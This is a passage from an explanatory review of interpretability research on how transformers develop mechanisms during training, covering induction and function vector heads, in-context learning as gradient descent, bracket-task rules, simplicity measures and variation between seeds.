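The method suppressed most copying. The HAPAX model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at repeating random tokens, and only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80% for the induction attention pattern, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Having fewer tokens to learn from doesn't fully explain the difference. After 5,000 steps, the HAPAX model repeated sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 93.5% for a control model that left out the same number of tokens at random.

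Şahin and colleagues then tested 34 few-shot tasks that require more than copying, such as naming capitals or forming plurals. In some tasks, the right answer often appears among the examples by chance, so they also ran a version that excluded such examples.

| Average accuracy on 34 tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| No example has the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

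When the examples did not contain the answer, the two models learned the tasks at about the same point in training. Function vector heads still formed in the HAPAX model, and removing them reduced its accuracy. A larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters, gave similar results on the tasks.

The token-loss difference, by contrast, rose suddenly in the ordinary model, as Olsson and colleagues had found, but got worse over training in the HAPAX model. When the researchers calculated it only at positions that copying could not predict, the sudden rise disappeared from the ordinary model and the two models performed similarly. The original measure had therefore mostly tracked copying, which makes its close connection with induction heads less surprising.

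The experiment counts against a strong version of the stepping-stone conjecture, in which a model needs a full set of induction heads before it can develop function vector heads. In BERT, by contrast, suppressing grammatical attention impaired the ability that usually follows it. A weaker version of the conjecture is still possible, in which induction heads may turn into function vector heads during ordinary training, but function vector heads can also develop in other ways.

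HAPAX weakened induction without eliminating it, and a little induction may be enough to help function vector heads form. Training lasted 19,900 steps, ending only about 4,000 steps after Yin and Steinhardt saw function vector heads appear in Pythia, so the experiment gives little evidence about how these heads develop later. The main results also come from one seed, although two further runs on different hardware showed the same trends. In a stricter version of HAPAX, which also left out near-repetitions, copying fell by 89%. When no example contained the answer, this version averaged 12.8% on the few-shot tasks, below the ordinary model. But it left out more than half of all tokens, which may have removed useful training as well as the incentive to copy.

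*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) took almost the opposite approach and built a copying component into the model. With 1.7 billion parameters, these models copied better than ordinary ones but formed only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. Together with the HAPAX results, this suggests that a model forms many induction heads because copying helps it predict text and no other part of the model already copies.

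### From copying to combining

Models may also change how they use a prompt long after function vector heads first appear. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with made-up words in *From Copying to Composition*. One prompt defines four endings: "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then shows three of the four combinations of size and number, such as "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and the model has to produce the word for many big wugs. Combining the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

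To find out which part of the prompt controlled the answer, the researchers blocked attention either to the copied ending or to the requested property ("many") and measured how much each block changed the model's preference between the two answers. Early in the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the copied ending mattered more. The requested property overtook it between 336 and 630 billion tokens. The model chose among the four possible endings with better-than-chance accuracy only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could produce the right word without being given options at about 3.6 trillion.

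Pythia's training ends at about 300 billion tokens, before the point where this change appeared in OLMo 2. Pythia-12B still preferred the copied answer, whereas the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B preferred the correct one. The model families differ in other ways too, but these results are a reason not to assume that the finished Pythia models use prompts the way newer models do.

Suppressing the copying heads did not make the correct mechanism appear. Yang and colleagues took a model with 360 million parameters and penalised ten heads that favoured the copied answer until they barely attended to it, but the model still never produced the right word. Models did learn the skill from further training on documents containing definitions of endings followed by questions about them. When the researchers trained a model directly on the task, accuracy rose at the same time as the change in control or before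 it, so the task itself does not require the order seen in pretraining.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

Von Oswald and colleagues developed another account of in-context learning, also starting with small transformers but using numbers instead of repeated tokens. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), they proposed that a transformer can, in effect, train a small model on the examples in its prompt while its own weights stay fixed.

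Suppose the prompt gives pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ) and asks for the y that goes with a new number x. A simple way to answer is to fit a line y = wx. Starting from w = 0, the error on the examples is ½Σ(yᵢ − wxᵢ)², and one step of gradient descent with step size η gives w = ηΣyᵢxᵢ. The prediction is then

ŷ = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢx).

An attention head can calculate this sum. It compares the new x with each xᵢ by multiplying them, and uses the result to decide how much of each yᵢ to bring in. (This requires linear attention, which leaves out the usual step that turns the comparisons into shares adding up to one.)

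With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new x of 3 and η = 0.1, the sum is 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3, half the right answer of 6. This first step corresponds to w = 1, which leaves errors of 1 and 2 on the examples. A second layer can apply the same rule to these errors and add 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5, which brings the prediction to 4.5. More layers bring it closer to 6.

The algebra proves that attention can perform gradient descent, but not that training will find this solution. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on regression problems. The trained networks behaved much like gradient descent, and in the simplest cases their weights matched the construction. This is strong evidence about those networks, but the researchers trained them specifically to solve regression problems from examples, whereas a language model learns to predict text and acquires few-shot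 learning as a by-product.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi challenged the extension to language models in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023). They argued that the constructed weights have properties that real models' weights lack. They also pointed out that the sum above doesn't depend on the order of the examples, while reordering them can change a language model's answers. In a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, they found that in-context learning and actual gradient descent on the same examples changed the model's predictions in different ways.

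These results do not rule out every version of the idea, since a language model might use a different learning rule or train a more complicated internal model. But a version that allows any learning rule would be very hard to test. Researchers have found induction heads and function vector heads in pretrained models and measured what happens when they are removed. The gradient-descent account would need similar evidence. For example, researchers could look for a group of heads in a language model whose outputs match the terms of a stated update rule, then test whether removing them changes the model's answers as that rule predicts.

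## When the first mechanism, the simplest account and the final mechanism differ

An explanation of a trained network can fail because it describes the mechanism that formed first, or the one that is easiest to describe, instead of the one the finished network uses. A small bracket task shows how these come apart. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were correct. They left out every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an impossible order, such as "())(". Two rules therefore fitted all the training data. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols, a string of length n is correct under each rule when

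counting: o(n) = c(n)

nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j.

All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. Their answers to the omitted strings showed which rule each had learned.

The first mechanism is the earliest one in training that produces the behaviour, even roughly. Some one-layer networks seem to have started with a cruder rule than counting or nesting, accepting any string that begins with an opening bracket. The simplest account is the least complicated explanation that fits the observed behaviour. For someone who has seen only ordinary strings, that is counting, because it needs only one comparison, while nesting needs one at every position. The final mechanism is whatever the finished network uses. The simplest account was right for one-layer networks trained with weight decay, which all ended up counting, but wrong for the many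 deeper networks that followed the nesting rule.

The first and final mechanisms are facts about the network at two points in training, while the simplest account is a description that depends on which behaviour the researcher has observed and how they measure simplicity.

### Several measures of simplicity

One measure of simplicity is description length. Nanda and colleagues trained a modular addition network on about 3,830 equations, each with 113 possible answers. A memorised list of the answers takes 3,830 × log₂ 113, or about 26,000 bits. Describing the circular algorithm takes its formula plus about 22 bits to specify its five frequencies out of 56 possible values.

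A second measure is the size of the weights, which weight decay penalises. A third is the local learning coefficient, λ. For a small permitted rise in loss, ε, halving ε divides the volume V(ε) of nearby settings by 2^λ, so

λ = −log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)].

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes λ as the number of bits it takes to specify weights whose loss is half as far from the best loss. Researchers also call an explanation simple when people find it easy to understand. Biderman and colleagues add a sense from the philosophy of science, in which a simple theory relies on few independent assumptions.

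Some of these measures agree fairly well. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) found that estimates of λ for Pythia models correlated closely with how much the models could be compressed.

The size of the weights is less dependable. In a linear network that multiplies its input by c and then by d, the settings c = d = 1 and c = 10, d = 0.1 compute the same function. The squared weights sum to 2 in the first case and 100.01 in the second, but λ is ½ in both.

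Measures of simplicity also conflict in networks that grok. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and its weights grew as it learned to generalise. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same for addition and subtraction. These networks became more complex by weight size but simpler by description length, because a rule that covers every sum is shorter than a list of memorised answers. For this reason, *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) argues for measuring complexity by compression.

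Weight size does track grokking in many other runs. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) examined 20 runs and found a clear delay between memorising and generalising in 14. In all 14, the weights were smaller when the network generalised than when it had memorised. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found that, under strong weight decay, networks grokked when the overall size of their weights fell to about 49, even when a change in step size made grokking take seven times as long. With weaker decay, the figure was about 63. The results are compatible if shrinking weights usually accompany grokking under weight decay but aren't necessary for it. The weight size at which networks grok depends on the training settings, so it can't measure the algorithm's complexity alone.

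Even the ranking of two rules by λ can change with the training data. Wang and Murfet returned to the bracket task and added training strings that both rules classify the same way. One set consisted of correctly nested strings with an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. These strings raised λ for networks that used nesting but hardly changed it for networks that counted. Bayesian theory predicts a preference for the solution with the lower λ when the losses are equal, so the added strings should have favoured counting. They trained 100 new networks on each dataset and scored their answers to the omitted strings by the nesting rule. Average accuracy was 31% with the original data and 0.4% with the added strings.

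A second set of strings, intended to favour nesting, raised the average to about 50%, but not in the way Wang and Murfet had predicted. They had meant to raise λ for counting, but λ fell for both kinds of network, and most for those that used nesting. Their reasoning also assumes that gradient descent prefers the same solutions as Bayesian theory, and they call this assumption a hypothesis.

### The cases compared

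The table applies the distinction to cases from earlier sections. In each, "simplest" needs a stated measure.

| Case | First mechanism | Simplest account | Final mechanism | Which coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition with weight decay | Memorised answers | Circular algorithm (shortest description) | Circular algorithm | Simplest and final |
| Few-shot tasks in the larger Pythia models | Induction heads | Copying from the prompt (easiest to understand) | Mainly function vector heads | First and simplest |
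| Early and middle layers of an image classifier | Many strongly class-selective neurons | One neuron for each class (easiest to understand) | Less selective neurons | First and simplest |
| Arithmetic in Pythia-6.9B | Many simple rules | One general algorithm (shortest description) | Many simple rules | First and final |
| Choosing "Mary" over "John" in Pythia-160M | Find the repeated name and copy the other | The same algorithm | The same algorithm, partly in different heads | All three |

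Any two of the first mechanism, the simplest account and the final mechanism can coincide, so neither how early a mechanism appears nor how simple it is reliably indicates that the finished model uses it. The few-shot and image cases are the most likely to mislead, because the early mechanism is also the easiest to understand. A researcher then has two reasons to believe, wrongly, that the finished model still uses it.

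The evidence is strongest for the circular algorithm and weaker for few-shot tasks, where some function vector heads may still perform induction. In the "Mary" example, the first mechanism, the simplest account and the final mechanism match only at the level of the algorithm, and Tigges and colleagues could have missed an earlier, different method.

### Simplified stand-ins for a trained model

Researchers often produce a simple account by simplifying the trained network itself, for instance by keeping only the main directions in its activations. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether such a simplified network behaves like the original.

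They first trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The second layer's attention head has to find the opening bracket that is still waiting for its partner. It does so by comparing a vector for the current position, the query, with the key of each earlier position. The researchers simplified this step in three ways:

- keep only the few directions in which the queries and keys vary most;
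- replace each query and key with the centre of a cluster of similar ones;
- give all the attention to the position with the highest score.

They calculated the directions and clusters from 1,000 training strings. With only four directions, the stand-in matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the stand-in often disagreed with it.

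The researchers' analysis suggests that the stand-ins kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions. In the string "( [ ]", the opening brackets have depths 1 and 2, and the next closing bracket should be ")". A head that attends to the most recent opening bracket at an odd depth correctly finds "(". Adding one more level of nesting gives "( [ { } ]", where the answer is still ")". The most recent opening bracket at an odd depth is now "{", at depth 3, so the head would wrongly predict "}".

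The third simplification erred in the other direction and overestimated how well the network generalised. It gave all the attention to one position. It matched the original network well on new patterns but did slightly better than the original on strings nested more than ten deep.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time and checked how often the prediction stayed the same, counting only cases the original model got right. On average, predictions stayed the same more often in Java than in JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the models had not trained on. The gap was largest for a head that seemed to be an induction head. When the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code, simplifying this head left 75% of predictions unchanged in Java and as few as 61% in a new language.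 Deeper nesting within Java caused no clear gap, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

Calculating the directions from a wider range of text might reduce the problem, but would not eliminate it if a feature that matters for unfamiliar inputs accounts for little of the variation in the activations. The study covered small models and simplified only one part at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger errors, and researchers have not yet measured this in large language models.

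### Different runs, different mechanisms

When two rules fit the training data equally well, the seed can decide which one a network learns. Li and colleagues' bracket networks fell into clusters by their answers to the strings omitted from training. One-layer networks never learned nesting, while two- and three-layer networks could learn either nesting or counting. Weight decay made counting more common in one- and three-layer networks and nesting more common in two-layer networks. If weight decay favours the simpler rule, which rule is simpler depends on the network's depth.

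A small third cluster used the first-symbol rule, but only on the omitted strings. That rule is wrong for half of the incorrect strings in the training data, so these networks must have used something better on the training data. Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. All the networks in this cluster had one layer and no weight decay, which fits the idea that weight decay removes unused structures. If they are right, a structure left over from early training can be undetectable on familiar strings and still determine the network's answer on unfamiliar ones.

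The researchers could often predict a network's rule from its attention on familiar strings. Networks were more likely to use nesting if they had a head that distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Yet some of these heads worked against the rule they predicted. When the researchers forced every head to spread its attention evenly, networks with one type of head became worse at applying the nesting rule to the omitted strings, while networks with another type became better. A head can therefore be a good sign of the final mechanism without being part of it. Li and colleagues consider such predictions valuable even when the head doesn't cause the behaviour.

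Spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, and its effects on familiar and omitted strings were weakly correlated (0.24). An ablation that barely lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs is therefore weak evidence that the ablated part is never necessary.

Even networks that behave alike can differ inside. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) trained two-layer transformers on another bracket task, and all reached at least 97% accuracy. Networks with different random starting weights had attention patterns that differed almost as much as random patterns. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), a network trained from one extra random seed solved the task about as well as the others but relied on attention in the first layer instead of the second.

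### How the training data settle the rule

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) varied the training data to find out what makes a network learn a grammatical rule rather than a shortcut. Their transformers turned statements into questions. The grammatical rule is to move the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the shortcut is to move the first one. Both give the right question for "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", but only the grammatical rule works for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". All the training questions fit both rules.

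The networks also practised copying statements, and what they learned depended on those statements. When none of the copied statements had a clause such as "who doesn't sing" between the subject and its verb, all 50 seeds learned the shortcut. When all of them did, most seeds learned the grammatical rule. All the networks answered the familiar type of question perfectly.

With a mixture of the two kinds of statement, some runs never settled. Qin and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and measured instability as

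(1/|T|) Σ |accuracy at checkpoint t − accuracy at checkpoint t − 1|,

where T is the set of checkpoints and the accuracy is for the unfamiliar questions. A run that rises steadily from 0 to 100% over 150 checkpoints scores about 0.007. One that keeps swinging between 20% and 80% scores 0.6. Stable runs on mixed data ended close to either 0 or 100%, so each had settled on one rule. In an unstable run, two neighbouring checkpoints could lead a researcher to opposite conclusions about what the network had learned, while the training loss gave no warning.

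The number of sentence structures among the copied statements also affected what the networks learned. With fewer than 5, training was stable, but the networks applied the grammatical rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the general rule. The sentences were artificial and used a vocabulary of only 72 words, so these exact thresholds are unlikely to apply to ordinary text.

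### Clusters near a threshold

Differences between seeds can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 networks, each from a different random seed, at each of several sizes to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. At many sizes, the networks formed two clusters, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The probability of a network being in the successful cluster rose gradually with size. The clusters also appeared when the researchers measured the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them.

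Suppose that 30% of small networks and 70% of large ones succeed. A researcher who trains one of each has a 49% chance of seeing only the large one succeed, which looks like a breakthrough. There is a 21% chance that both fail, a 21% chance that both succeed, and a 9% chance that only the small one succeeds.

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times costs too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and trained them further. The new training text was mostly news, with 10% multiple-choice questions. The 80 versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two clusters, one of which rarely gave a valid answer. All 80 versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored near chance or better. However, the versions of each model shared most of their pretrained weights, and the two clusters differed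 mainly in answer format, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how mechanisms vary between full training runs.

Larger networks can differ more from one another than smaller ones do. On a question-forming task, three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy on unfamiliar sentences and rarely applied either rule consistently. Most six-layer networks reached 100%, but some scored 0%, so an explanation of a typical three-layer network would not have described either group.

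### Telling the cases apart

The easiest test requires only the finished model. Researchers can work out what each proposed account predicts for a wide range of inputs, then test the model on those where the predictions differ. For the bracket networks, these are strings such as "())(". For few-shot learning, they include prompts in which none of the examples contains the right answer, so copying must fail. Researchers testing a simplified stand-in should also compare it with the original on such inputs. This test identifies the rule a model follows but not the circuit that implements it, since several circuits can implement the same rule.

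To find the parts responsible, researchers can run the same ablation on several checkpoints, including the last, using both familiar inputs and inputs on which the accounts disagree. If removing a head hurts performance early in training but not at the end, the head has probably lost its role or gained a backup. Removing the possible backups as well would help to tell which. If the important heads change but the steps they carry out stay the same, the algorithm has persisted. Late checkpoints matter because some heads in Pythia exchanged roles near the end of training.

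Repeating the analysis with other seeds shows whether the explanation applies to the training setup or only to one run, but a small sample can miss a less common mechanism. If a fifth of runs develop a different mechanism, a sample of five seeds will miss it 33% of the time and a sample of ten 11% of the time. Bringing the risk below 5% takes 14 seeds. Repeating the analysis is practical for small models. Rivière and Trott tracked attention to ambiguous words at all 154 checkpoints of nine runs, or 1,386 saved networks, each with 14 million parameters.

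Researchers then need to repeat the tests in a larger model and look for heads with the same function, which may be in different layers. They should use more than one seed if they have enough compute, because a single run may fall into either of two clusters. If the larger model passes the behavioural test but the ablation has no effect, the model may use another mechanism or have several copies of the same one. Ablating the candidate heads in groups can help distinguish these possibilities, as long as the researchers test inputs on which a backup would fail.
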